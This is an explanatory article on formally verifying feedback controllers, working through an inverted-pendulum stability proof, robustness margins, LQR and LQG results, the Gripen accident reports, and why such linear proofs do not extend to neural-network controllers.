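# Formal verification of linear and neural-network controllers in safety-critical systems

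## Feedback control and what a guarantee says

Formally verifying a controller means proving mathematically that the machine it controls will behave as required under stated conditions. A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and commands actuators (motors, valves, throttles), usually many times a second. Aircraft, cars, drones and chemical plants depend on controllers, and some controller failures can kill people. Engineers can often write the proof on a page if the controller consists of a few fixed numbers. No comparable proof is available for a large neural network, so whoever has to vouch for one relies on partial methods, which rest on quite different assumptions from one another. Comparing these methods requires some vocabulary from control engineering and a clear idea of what a guarantee means.

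### The loop

Cruise control is the usual first example of feedback control. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) describes it with four quantities: the throttle position, which the controller sets; the car's speed, which it measures; the driver's desired speed; and the slope of the road, which acts as a disturbance. The controller compares the measured speed with the desired speed and adjusts the throttle according to the difference. The car is the *plant*, a term that can mean either the physical system under control or the mathematical model of it. Using one word for both is convenient but can be a little misleading, because a proof is always about the model.

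The *state* of the plant is the list of numbers that, together with future commands and disturbances, determines what the plant does next. In a crude model of the car, the state is just the speed. A finer model would add the engine speed and the gear.

The controller acts on the car and the car's speed acts back on the controller, so the two form a *closed loop*. An open-loop design would fix the throttle at the position that gives 100 km/h on the flat, and the car would slow on the first hill. Feedback corrects for the hill, a heavier load or a worn engine. But Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, warn that badly applied feedback can cause oscillation or even runaway behaviour, and that cause-and-effect reasoning about a loop is circular, so the system must be analysed as a whole. For example, if the cruise controller reacts strongly to speed readings that arrive late, it keeps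 opening the throttle after the car has recovered, then closes it too late, and the swings can grow. Neither the car nor the control program has this fault by itself. For the same reason, Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, separate checks on a neural network alone, where the requirements concern its outputs, from checks on the whole loop, where they concern the state of the plant.

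Sampling and hardware limits complicate every digital control loop. A digital controller works by *sampling*: it reads the sensors at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. The racing drone in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), which flew against human champions in April 2025, computes new motor commands 500 times a second, so it holds each command for two milliseconds even if conditions change. Actuators also have limits. A throttle cannot open past fully open, and when a controller asks for more than that, the loop stops following any equations that ignore the limit. Sensors have limits too. The same drone's accelerometers can measure only up to 16 g. In hard turns the acceleration exceeded that limit, the readings became erratic, the drone's estimate of its own state drifted away from the truth, and several flights ended in crashes.

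### The pendulum

The worked example in later sections is an inverted pendulum: a rod with a weight at its tip, hinged at the bottom, with a motor at the hinge that tries to keep it upright. Its state has two parts, the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. The command is the motor's torque u. With mass m, length ℓ, friction b and gravity g, the model is

$$\dot\theta=\omega,\qquad \dot\omega=\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta-\frac{b}{m\ell^2}\,\omega+\frac{u}{m\ell^2},\qquad |u|\le u_{\max}.$$

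The dot denotes a rate of change. The sine term represents gravity, which makes any small lean grow when there is no controller. If the torque limit $u_{\max}$ is smaller than $mg\ell$, there is an angle beyond which the motor is too weak to push a resting rod straight back up, whatever controller is used.

Sampling turns the equations into a step-by-step rule, $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$, where $x_k$ is the state at the k-th sample. A controller is then a function π that turns the state into a command, and the closed loop is

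$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,\pi(x_k)).$$

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the same notation in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on checking such loops by computer.

### Linear, near-linear and neural controllers

A *linear controller* makes its command a fixed weighted sum of measured or estimated quantities. The weights are its gains. For the pendulum,

$$u=-k_1\theta-k_2\omega,$$

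or $u=-Kx$ for a state of any length. The most common design in practice, according to Åström and Murray, is the PID controller, which works on the error e between the desired and the measured value:

$$u=K_P\,e+K_I\int e\,dt+K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}.$$

The three gains of a PID controller weight the current error, its integral over time and its rate of change. The controller has to store the integral, so the state of the closed loop includes it.

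A *near-linear controller* has the form $u=-Kx+\delta(x)$, with a known bound such as $|\delta(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\lVert x\rVert$ over a stated operating range. The bound lets a proof treat $\delta(x)$ as a limited error. Engineers model plants the same way, as a linear part plus a bounded error. For the pendulum, $\sin\theta$ is 4 per cent less than $\theta$ at half a radian (29 degrees) from upright and 16 per cent less at one radian, so a linear model with a small error allowance is accurate near upright and less accurate at larger angles.

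A *neural-network controller* passes the state through layers of simple units. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice in verification work is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)=\max(0,s)$, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. With two hidden layers the controller is

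$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2z_1+b_2),\qquad u=W_3z_2+b_3.$$

An automatic procedure called training sets the weights $W_i$ and biases $b_i$ by adjusting them to improve a score. Some networks use smooth functions instead of the ReLU. The two networks that Bahnam and colleagues raced against the human pilots used the hyperbolic tangent.

The ReLU itself is nothing exotic. Take a linear law $v=-Kx$ and clip it at the torque limit, as every real motor does. The result is

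$$u=-u_{\max}+\mathrm{ReLU}(v+u_{\max})-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-u_{\max}),$$

which is a neural network with two neurons. Control engineers have lived with that one for a long time. The networks now in use are a good deal larger.

### How large controllers are

A standard model of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, has twelve state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. A linear law that computes each of the four motor commands as a weighted sum of all twelve variables has 4 × 12 = 48 weights, called gains. The modeller chooses which variables make up the state. Bahnam and colleagues, for example, simulate their drone with seventeen, using four for orientation and adding the speed of each motor.

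Learned flight controllers have thousands of parameters (weights and biases). *RAPTOR* (2025) presents a small network meant to fly almost any quadrotor without retraining. *VLN on the Fly* (2026), which describes a navigation system that uses this network, reports that the network has 2,084 parameters. The racing network in *MonoRace* has 24 inputs, three layers of 64 neurons and four motor commands, which works out to 10,180 parameters. An earlier racing policy, in *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), has the same layers but 20 inputs, which works out to 9,924 parameters.

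Models that work from camera images are much larger. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model with about five billion parameters that turns images and a written instruction into arm movements. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that outputs the car's path for the next six seconds and comes in sizes from half a billion to seven billion parameters. The largest of these is the robot policy in *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which builds on a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters. Each movement takes less computation than that figure suggests, because the model activates only a fraction of its weights for any piece of input and the robot policy never runs the second half of the model's layers.

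| Controller | What it outputs | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| PID loop, as in cruise control | one command | 3 |
| Linear state feedback, twelve-state quadrotor | four motor commands | 48 |
| General quadrotor policy, *RAPTOR* | four motor commands | 2,084 |
| Drone-racing policy, Bahnam and colleagues | four motor commands | 10,180 |
| Driving model, *Alpamayo-R1* | a six-second path | 0.5 to 7 billion |
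| Robot model, Ai and colleagues | a short run of arm movements | about 5 billion |
| Robot model, Yu and colleagues | a short run of arm movements | 552 billion, plus the part that generates movements |

ScaleVLA differs in more than size. It takes about a fifth of a second to compute a sequence of movements. In one set of simulated tasks, it computes sixteen movements and carries out eight before it uses new camera images, so the loop is open with respect to vision during those eight. It also starts each computation from random noise, so the same image can lead to different movements. To describe it, $\pi$ in $u=\pi(x)$ must take the noise as a further argument.

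### What one may want to prove

*Stability* means, for the pendulum, that a rod that starts near upright stays near upright. Formally, for every tolerance ε there is a distance δ such that a state that starts within δ of the target stays within ε of it forever. Engineers usually want asymptotic stability, which also requires the state to return to the target. *Safety*, in the narrow sense used here, means that the state never enters a set the engineer has marked as forbidden, such as a lean of more than 30 degrees or a gap of less than ten metres to the car ahead. *Reaching a goal* means that the state enters a target set within some time, as when the drone passes eleven gates in order, twice. *Robustness* means that any of these properties still holds when the real plant differs from the model.

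Proving one of these properties does not prove the others. A stable pendulum can swing past the forbidden angle on its way back to upright. A pendulum that rocks forever within the permitted range is safe but never settles, and a parked car is safe without ever reaching its destination.

### Proofs, checks, estimates and tests

The evidence for a property also varies in strength. A *proof* in the full sense covers every starting state in some set and all future time. A *bounded check* also covers every starting state, but only for a limited number of steps. A *statistical estimate* uses randomly drawn runs to give a failure rate with a stated confidence. A *test* consists of one or more particular runs. One failure in a test refutes a claim of safety, so testers deliberately search for failing runs, a practice called falsification. Successful tests, however many, do not establish safety from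 untried starting states.

The racing drone shows how easily the weaker kinds of guarantee can be confused. Its most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4 per cent). As tests, these flights show that the network can fly the course. If they were a random sample of independent, similar flights, the five failures would put the failure rate between about 4 and 25 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, far above what an aviation authority would accept. They were hardly such a sample, though, since most of the mishaps were related to development or hardware. Bahnam and colleagues also ran each network 100 times in simulation, varying the drone's properties by up to 30 per cent, and about 90 per cent of the runs succeeded. That estimate applies only to the simulator's distribution of runs, and they found that the simulated crash rates predicted the real ones poorly because the simulator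 did not model the errors of the drone's vision accurately.

Computer programs do most of the checking that aims to prove properties of neural networks. The program in Li and colleagues' tutorial returns one of three verdicts: verified, falsified or unknown. A method is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether the system is safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

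A small example shows how a program can return "unknown" for a true claim. Let $h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for x between −1 and 1, and suppose the claim is that h stays below 1.5. The claim is true because h is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 on this range. A program that bounds the two terms separately finds that each lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds the sum between 0 and 2. That range is an *over-approximation*: it contains every value h can take, and here it also contains values h can't take. The program can't confirm the claim and has no counterexample, so it returns "unknown". If it splits the range of x at zero, one term is zero on each half, the upper bound drops to 1, and the program returns "verified". Li and colleagues' program has a stage that keeps splitting in this way, which they call the complete verifier. They also note that it runs under a time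 limit in practice, so it can still return "unknown".

### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee about a controller, whatever the method, has the same form: if the plant lies in this set and the start lies in that set, then this property holds. In symbols,

$$\text{for all } p\in P \text{ and all } x_0\in X_0:\quad \text{the loop with plant } p \text{ and start } x_0 \text{ has the property.}$$

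The set P contains all the masses, frictions, delays, disturbances and sensor errors the engineer allows for, and $X_0$ contains the permitted starting states. A bounded check adds a time limit to the property, and a statistical estimate replaces "for all" with a probability.

A proof is stronger the wider those sets are. One theorem about the pendulum might assume an exactly known mass and a start within a hundredth of a degree of upright, while another allows any mass within 20 per cent of nominal and any start within 30 degrees. Both could be summarised as "the controller is stable", but only the second is useful to someone building the machine from real parts. Widening one set tends to narrow the other. A heavier tip needs more torque at every angle, so the same motor can recover the rod from a smaller range of starting angles.

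A real system can also leave the sets that a proof assumes. During the racing drone's fastest lap, the measured forces, turning moments and motor speeds mostly stayed within 30 per cent of the nominal model, but sometimes went outside that band. The drone still finished the lap, but a hypothetical proof that assumed the 30 per cent band would not have applied to those moments.

For a pendulum or a drone, P and $X_0$ are at least easy to write down as ranges of a few physical quantities. No such ranges describe every image a kitchen camera might capture. The limits of what a large model can handle therefore have to be found through trials, and they can be close to the conditions it already handles well. ScaleVLA succeeded in 97 and 99 per cent of attempts on two sets of simulated tasks, but its average fell to 45 per cent when Yu and colleagues changed the objects or surroundings in those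 tasks without retraining it.

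## Proving a linear controller safe

A stability proof for a small linear controller takes about a page of arithmetic. The inverted pendulum shows how it goes. Let the rod be 0.5 m long, with a mass of 0.5 kg at its tip and no friction at the hinge, and let gravity be 1 m/s², which is weaker than on the Moon but keeps the numbers round. The model becomes

$$\ddot\theta=2\sin\theta+8u,$$

with the angle in radians and the torque u in newton metres. The controller has a gain of 1 on the angle and 0.5 on the angular velocity:

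$$u=-\theta-0.5\,\omega .$$

For now, we assume the motor can supply any torque the controller commands. We add a torque limit later, which weakens the result considerably.

### The rod near upright

Near upright, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so engineers replace one with the other. This step, called linearisation, turns the model into $\ddot\theta=2\theta+8u$. With no controller its solutions grow like $e^{1.41t}$, so a small lean doubles about every half second. With the controller,

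$$\ddot\theta=2\theta+8(-\theta-0.5\,\dot\theta)=-6\theta-4\dot\theta .$$

Trying a solution of the form $e^{st}$ gives $s^2+4s+6=0$, whose roots are −2 ± 1.41i. The real part determines whether the motion grows or dies away. Here it is −2, so the motion shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every half second. The imaginary part adds a swing with a period of 4.4 seconds, but the lean has practically vanished before the first swing is complete.

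The same calculation covers every possible pair of gains. For $u=-k_1\theta-k_2\omega$ the equation is

$$s^2+8k_2\,s+(8k_1-2)=0,$$

and both roots have negative real parts exactly when both coefficients are positive. The linear loop is therefore asymptotically stable when the angle gain exceeds 0.25 and the rate gain exceeds 0, and not otherwise. Both conditions make physical sense. At a small lean θ gravity turns the rod over with a torque of 0.25θ, which the motor has to beat. The hinge has no friction, so all the damping has to come from the rate gain.

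For a larger plant, the roots are hard to find by hand, but a computer can find them as the eigenvalues of a matrix. For the twelve-state quadrotor near hover, the matrix is 12 × 12, and a laptop computes its eigenvalues in well under a second.

The result so far applies only to the linear model. A standard theorem extends it to the model with the real sine term for starts close enough to upright, but doesn't specify how close.

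### Gain and delay margins

No plant matches its model exactly, so engineers also want to know how much error the loop tolerates. Suppose the motor delivers c times the requested torque. Both gains are then multiplied by c, and the equation becomes $s^2+4cs+(8c-2)=0$. The loop is stable for every c above 0.25, so the delivered torque can fall almost to a quarter of the requested torque or rise without limit. Engineers quote gain margins in decibels, where 6 dB is a factor of two, so the pendulum's factor of four is a downward margin of 12 dB.

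Delay takes a little more work. Imagine cutting the loop at the motor, feeding in a sine wave of torque at frequency $\Omega$, and recording the torque that the controller requests in response. Apart from a minus sign, the ratio of the returning wave to the original is

$$L(s)=\frac{4s+8}{s^2-2},\qquad s=i\Omega .$$

A wave that returned the same size as the original and in step with it would sustain itself forever, so we first find the frequency at which the sizes match. Setting $|L|=1$ gives $\Omega^4-12\,\Omega^2-60=0$, so $\Omega$ = 3.97 radians per second. At that frequency the returning wave is ahead of the original by 63 degrees (1.105 radians), which is the *phase margin*. A delay of τ seconds reduces the margin by $\Omega\tau$ radians, so the margin reaches zero when τ is 1.105/3.97, or about 0.28 seconds.

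Sampling uses up part of the delay margin. A digital controller that holds each command for an interval h adds an average delay of h/2. For the racing drone, which receives 500 commands a second, that delay is one millisecond. When the hold is modeled exactly, the pendulum's longest workable sampling interval is 0.52 seconds, close to twice the delay margin, as expected.

Each of these margins allows for one error and assumes everything else is perfect. The unlimited upward gain margin is especially fragile. With a loop delay of 0.05 seconds, well inside the delay margin, the gains can increase only by a factor of about 7.5 before the rod starts to oscillate.

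### A Lyapunov function for the pendulum

The roots describe a linear model. A proof that includes the sine term needs an argument that also works for nonlinear systems, and the usual one generalises the idea of energy. A marble in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, and we can know this without calculating its path. A *Lyapunov function* V takes the place of energy in the proof. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory.

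For a linear loop $\dot x=Ax$ one can look for a quadratic function $V(x)=x^{\mathsf T}Px$, where P is a symmetric matrix. Differentiating along the motion gives

$$\dot V=x^{\mathsf T}(A^{\mathsf T}P+PA)\,x .$$

The engineer picks a positive definite matrix Q, meaning one with $x^{\mathsf T}Qx>0$ for every nonzero x, and solves the *Lyapunov equation* $A^{\mathsf T}P+PA=-Q$. The simplest choice is the identity matrix. For the pendulum this gives three linear equations in the three entries of P:

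$$-12\,p_{12}=-1,\qquad 2p_{12}-8p_{22}=-1,\qquad p_{11}-4p_{12}-6p_{22}=0 .$$

The solution is

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}1.208&0.083\\0.083&0.146\end{bmatrix},\qquad V=1.208\,\theta^2+0.167\,\theta\omega+0.146\,\omega^2 .$$

A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix is positive definite when its top-left entry and its determinant are both positive. Here they are 1.208 and 0.169, so V is positive away from upright, and by construction it falls at the rate $\theta^2+\omega^2$. For a linear loop, this only confirms the stability that the roots already established, but unlike the roots, P can still be used when the loop is no longer linear.

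### Every angle at once

Write the sine term as $\sin\theta=r\,\theta$, where r stands for the ratio sin θ / θ. Near upright r is 1. It falls as the rod leans, turns negative past 180 degrees, and reaches its lowest value, −0.217, at about 257 degrees. The ratio never leaves the interval from −0.217 to 1, a fact called a *sector bound* because the graph of the sine stays between two straight lines through the origin. The closed loop is then

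$$\ddot\theta=-(8-2r)\,\theta-4\dot\theta ,$$

and the coefficient of θ always lies between −6 and −8.434. The two extremes are linear loops with matrices

$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-6&-4\end{bmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\-8.434&-4\end{bmatrix}.$$

At any instant the pendulum moves according to a weighted average of the two, $\lambda A_1+(1-\lambda)A_2$, with a weight λ that changes as the rod moves. Putting each extreme into the formula for $\dot V$, with the same P as before, gives

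$$A_1^{\mathsf T}P+PA_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad A_2^{\mathsf T}P+PA_2=\begin{bmatrix}-1.406&-0.355\\-0.355&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both matrices are negative definite. For the second, the top-left entry is negative and the determinant is positive (1.28). The formula for $\dot V$ is linear in A, so at a state where the loop mixes the extremes in proportions λ and 1 − λ, $\dot V$ is a weighted average of two negative numbers and is therefore negative. This property of averages is called *convexity*, and it means that checking two small matrices covers every angle. The same argument also shows that V falls by at least 47 per cent every second from any starting state.

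The proof also gives a safety guarantee. V never increases along a trajectory, so the trajectory stays inside the contour of V on which it started. These contours are ellipses, and their shape implies that a rod released at rest never leans more than about 2 per cent further than its starting angle. A rod released at 29 degrees, for example, never reaches 30. However, the angle θ counts full turns, so a rod that has gone once round to upright has θ = 360 degrees, and the controller will turn it all the way back.

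The same matrix P must work for both extremes because two loops can each be stable and still form an unstable system when the plant alternates between them. A child's swing, for example, slows to a stop if the child holds their legs still in either position, but goes higher if the child moves them at the right moments. If a single V decreases under both loops, no pattern of switching can increase it.

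The same argument can handle uncertainty about the plant. If the tip mass can be anywhere within 20 per cent of its nominal value, the 8 in the model becomes a number between 6.67 and 10. With two uncertain quantities, the mass and the ratio r, there are four extreme loops to check instead of two. The same P passes all four checks, so the guarantee holds for every mass in the range and every starting angle. Each additional independent quantity doubles the number of extreme loops, so a model with ten uncertain quantities has 1,024.

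### The general tools

The pendulum's P came from a lucky choice of Q. In general an engineer asks a solver to find a matrix P that satisfies

$$P\succ0,\qquad A_1^{\mathsf T}P+PA_1\prec0,\qquad A_2^{\mathsf T}P+PA_2\prec0,$$

where the curly signs mean positive and negative definite. Such conditions are *linear matrix inequalities*, since the unknown entries of P enter them linearly. The average of two solutions is again a solution, so the solver faces a convex problem, with no local optima in which to get stuck. P has three unknown entries for the pendulum and 78 for a twelve-state quadrotor.

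Solvers round their numbers, so a careful engineer rechecks the answer in exact arithmetic. This is easy for the pendulum because the entries of P are exactly 58/48, 4/48 and 7/48. If the solver finds no P, the loop may still be stable, because some stable loops have no quadratic Lyapunov function. The method is sound but not complete, as the previous section defined those terms.

Engineers can reach the same conclusion through frequencies. They write the pendulum as a linear part, $\ddot\theta+4\dot\theta+8\theta=2w$, driven by the sine term $w=\sin\theta$. At frequency $\Omega$ the linear part multiplies the amplitude of a sine wave by $2/\sqrt{\Omega^4+64}$, which is never more than a quarter, and $\sin\theta$ is never larger in size than $\theta$. A signal therefore shrinks to at most a quarter of its size each time it goes round the loop, and dies out. This argument is the small-gain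 theorem. The *circle criterion* sharpens it by using both edges of the sector. Its test is graphical, and requires the curve traced by the linear part's frequency response to stay clear of a certain disc. *A Multiloop Generalization of the Circle Criterion for Stability Margin Analysis* (Safonov and Athans, 1979) extended the criterion to plants with several feedback loops, so that engineers could calculate stability margins for them.

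When errors can occur in several known places in a loop, engineers use the *structured singular value*. Its reciprocal is the size of the smallest combination of errors in those places that destabilises the loop. Computing the structured singular value exactly is hard in general, so programs usually compute upper and lower bounds on it.

### The torque limit

Now suppose the motor can supply at most 0.2 newton metres. Gravity pulls the rod over with a torque of 0.25 sin θ, which exceeds 0.2 beyond 53 degrees. Past that angle no controller can push a resting rod straight back up, though one might swing it round through the bottom. The guarantee therefore no longer covers every starting angle and holds only locally, near upright.

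This happens with every unstable linear plant. Stein explains why in *Respect the Unstable* (2003), a lecture he first gave in 1989. Along the plant's unstable direction, its tendency to move away from the target grows in proportion to its distance from the target, but the correction is limited. Far enough out, the correction is too weak to bring the plant back. The same holds if the limit is on how fast the actuator can move.

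To find the region that remains, the proof has to account for the motor's limit. With the rod at rest, the controller commands more than 0.2 as soon as the rod leans by 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees. The crudest fix is to consider only states from which the command never exceeds the limit. The largest contour of V on which the command is always 0.2 or less is V = 0.0186, and it contains resting starts up to 7.1 degrees. The earlier proof applies unchanged to any start inside this contour.

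Another function does better:

$$V_2=0.375\,\theta^2+0.25\,\theta\omega+0.0625\,\omega^2 .$$

Let v = θ + 0.5ω be the size of the torque requested, apart from its sign, and let σ be the fraction of it that the motor delivers. For the linearised pendulum,

$$\dot V_2=-\tfrac12\theta^2+(1-2\sigma)\,v^2 ,$$

so V₂ falls as long as the motor supplies more than half of what the controller asks for, that is, as long as the request stays below 0.4. The largest contour inside that region is V₂ = 0.04. Restoring the sine term adds at most 0.02θ² there, too little to matter beside the ½θ². The guarantee now covers resting starts up to 18.7 degrees.

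The physical limit is 53 degrees, and the motor can at least start moving a resting rod back towards upright from any smaller angle. The true *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the loop returns to upright, is therefore probably much larger than the proven one. A more elaborate function would cover some of the difference. Although the gain margin allows the gain to fall to a quarter, it can't replace such a proof because it covers only constant reductions, and the reduction from clipping varies from moment to moment.

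### Optimal gains

The function V₂ has a respectable origin. In a *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, the engineer writes down a cost for errors and for effort and computes the gains that minimise it. The pendulum's gains of 1 and 0.5 are exactly those that minimise

$$\int_0^\infty\left(\tfrac12\theta^2+u^2\right)dt$$

for the linearised model, and V₂ is the lowest total cost achievable from each state.

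LQR designs come with guaranteed margins. For the pendulum,

$$|1+L(i\Omega)|^2=1+\frac{32}{(\Omega^2+2)^2},$$

so L always stays at least a distance 1 from the point −1, where a wave would sustain itself. Every LQR loop with one command obeys the same inequality, which Rudolf Kalman discovered. From it follow a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, freedom to raise the gain without limit, and freedom to cut it by half, as Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, note. The 60 degrees come from an equilateral triangle. At the critical frequency L is at distance 1 from zero, and it can't be closer than 1 to the point −1 either. The pendulum's own margins, a quarter and 63 degrees, are somewhat better than the guarantee.

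Safonov and Athans (1977) proved in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* that the robustness extends to plants with several commands, and to errors that are nonlinear or change over time. The guarantee assumes that the controller measures the whole state. Bernhardsson and Åström add in their *Control System Design* lecture slides that the cost function must contain no products of state and command.

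Few real controllers measure the whole state, so engineers usually estimate it with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that runs a copy of the plant model and corrects it with each noisy measurement. Applying LQR gains to this estimate gives a *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller. Both parts are optimal, but that does not guarantee that the combination keeps any of LQR's stability margin.

It need not keep any, as Doyle's counterexample of 1978 proves. The plant has two states,

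$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u,$$

and a noisy sensor that reads only x₁. The designer chooses a weight q on the error $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and a strength σ for the disturbances the filter should expect. (This σ has nothing to do with the motor.) The optimal controller gains are then both $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and the filter gains both $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. If the real plant responds to commands m times as strongly as the filter assumes, the loop can be stable only if

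$$1+(1-m)\,f d>0 .$$

When q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10, and an increase of just over 1 per cent in the plant's response makes the loop unstable. Larger values of q and σ can make this tolerance arbitrarily small. The filter predicts the effect of each command from its own model, so when the model is slightly wrong, the controller acts on a wrong estimate as if it were correct.

Designers can often recover much of the lost margin by designing the filter for more disturbance at the plant's input than there really is. But they have to calculate the margins of each LQG design separately, because a controller that is optimal for the model won't necessarily tolerate errors in the model.

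### Margins in flight control

According to Stein, military flight-control specifications usually require a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees. The pendulum easily meets these requirements, but some aircraft can't, and linear theory can show this before anyone designs a controller.

The argument uses the *sensitivity* S = 1/(1 + L), the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at each frequency. Below 1 the feedback helps, and above 1 it makes matters worse. Hendrik Bode's integral relates the two:

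$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\Omega)|\,d\Omega=\pi\sum \mathrm{Re}\,p ,$$

where the sum runs over the unstable roots p of the loop without feedback. For a stable plant and controller the right-hand side is zero, so every improvement at some frequencies costs an equal deterioration at others. Instability adds to the bill. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move it around but never gets rid of any.

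The integral holds in this form only if L falls off faster than 1/Ω at high frequencies, as it does in all real hardware. The idealised pendulum doesn't meet this condition because its motor and sensors respond instantly, so its L shrinks only in proportion to 1/Ω. Its sensitivity is below 1 at every frequency, which no real machine could achieve.

Stein applies the integral to the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions its unstable root was 6 radians per second, which he likens to balancing a one-foot stick by hand. The usable frequencies ended at about 40 radians per second, where the fuselage began to bend and the computers, sampling 80 times a second, could no longer follow the signals accurately. If control must be useful up to 3 radians per second, the integral implies that the sensitivity reaches at least 1.75 at some frequency. A loop designed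 to meet that limit had a phase margin of at most 35 degrees.

Several teams had looked for a controller that met the specification, but their modern design software hid the problem, and they recognised the limit only late in the project. The X-29 flew because the authorities granted an exemption. Engineers measured its margins in flight, and it completed 374 test flights without an accident. Stein's rule of thumb is that the usable range of frequencies should extend to at least ten times the unstable root, but the X-29's extended to less than seven times.

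An aircraft also responds differently at different speeds and altitudes, so one set of gains rarely suits the whole *flight envelope*, the permitted range of flight conditions. The common solution is gain scheduling. Guo (2010), in *Gain Scheduling for a Passenger Aircraft Control System to Satisfy Handling Qualities*, designs linear controllers for individual flight conditions and a scheduler that interpolates between their gains as conditions change.

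Before such a system flies, engineers have to *clear* it. They lay a grid over the envelope, linearise the aircraft at each point and check the margins there. A grid of 20 speeds, 15 heights and 5 loadings, for example, gives 1,500 linear models, which a computer can check quickly. These checks do not prove that the aircraft is safe throughout the envelope. The worst case may lie between two grid points, and a loop that is stable at each fixed speed may still become unstable while the speed is changing. Two matrices were enough for the pendulum because every condition in between was a mixture of them and one P covered both, but this does not automatically hold for an aircraft. Engineers can refine the grid and test the transitions in simulation, or look for a Lyapunov function that covers the whole range, as the pendulum's does.

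The linear models in the grid also usually leave out the actuator limits.

### The Gripen accidents

The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is aerodynamically unstable by design, so its computers must stabilise it continuously. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, on one of its first flights. Stein reports that the cause was an unstable oscillation in which the actuators had reached their limits, and that Saab redesigned the control laws. A second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons.

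The limit that matters here is how fast a control surface can move. Suppose the controller commands a sine wave that calls for twice the available speed. The surface then moves back and forth at full speed, tracing a triangular wave that is smaller than the command and lags it by about 38 degrees. At 2.2 times the available speed, the lag reaches 45 degrees, equal to the customary phase margin. This calculation is approximate, but it explains why such failures come on suddenly. The loop has the full margin found by the linear analysis while the commands are small. In Stein's simulations of an X-29 controller with rate limits, a slightly larger command turned a normal response into a complete loss of control.

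Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the Swedish accident board's account of the second crash, describes a display flight over a festival in central Stockholm. After a slow, tight left turn at about 300 km/h, the pilot briefly moved the stick all the way to the right to level the wings. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the aircraft's response began to lag behind the stick. He corrected repeatedly as the response kept coming late, which engineers call a pilot-induced oscillation because the pilot has become part of the control loop and his reactions add to the delay. His commands and the stabilising system's added up, and within about 2.5 seconds the pitching had grown so large that the aircraft stalled, too low to recover. The pilot, who was also flying in the 1989 accident, ejected unhurt. About fifteen people reported injuries, most of them minor.

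Apart from a faulty map display, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The investigators concluded that it was airworthy and that every Gripen had the same flaw. Saab's developers knew the aircraft could stall in this way, but had judged the margin sufficient because they assumed no pilot would steer like that. They had studied the control surfaces' rate limits thoroughly for landing, but nobody had analysed them deeply enough over the whole flight envelope open to pilots.

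In the terms of the previous section, the clearance assumed sets that were too small. The crashed aircraft was lighter than the test aircraft, and its stick was easier to move and travelled further sideways. Test pilots had also moved the stick less in the simulator than in flight, so the simulations underestimated how hard a pilot would drive the control surfaces. The Gripen had a warning for saturated control surfaces, but it appeared only after the pilot had lost control. The designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one.

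Statens haverikommission also found that the control laws had become so complex that reviewers had difficulty seeing fully how they worked.

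## Why the linear methods do not carry over to large networks

The proofs for the pendulum rest on one fact about its controller: it applies the same two gains in every state. One extra neuron is enough to change that. Add a ReLU to the linear law,

$$u=-\theta-0.5\,\omega+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta-0.5),$$

and the command stays the same up to a lean of 0.5 radians (29 degrees), where the new neuron starts to push the rod over. With unlimited torque, a rod released at rest at 38 degrees still returns to upright. One released at 39 degrees falls.

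Linearisation at upright misses the fault because the two controllers are the same function near upright, so the linearised loop has the same roots and margins as before. The linear analysis is still correct, since it establishes stability only for starts close enough to upright. But the pendulum's sine term deviates from its linear model gradually, at a known rate, whereas a ReLU network can change slope abruptly at any distance from the target. An engineer can see the faulty term in a formula this short, but in a network with ten thousand weights the same fault could come from many neurons that each look harmless.

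Linear systems also obey *superposition*: the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Engineers can therefore describe a linear loop by its response to sine waves, one frequency at a time, and can fully determine a linear controller with twelve inputs from twelve measurements. The modified controller commands −0.4 for a resting lean of 0.4 radians. If superposition held, it would command −0.8 for twice the lean, but it commands +0.1, which is in the wrong direction. Tests using only leans below 0.5 radians (29 degrees) would not reveal this.

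Stability margins have the same problem. For the linear controller, the delivered torque could fall almost to a quarter of the requested torque before the loop became unstable. With the extra neuron, the tolerance depends on where the rod starts. The same limit holds from 10 degrees, but from 36 degrees the rod returns at full torque and falls at half torque. A margin for a nonlinear loop therefore means little without the set of starting states and disturbances to which it applies.

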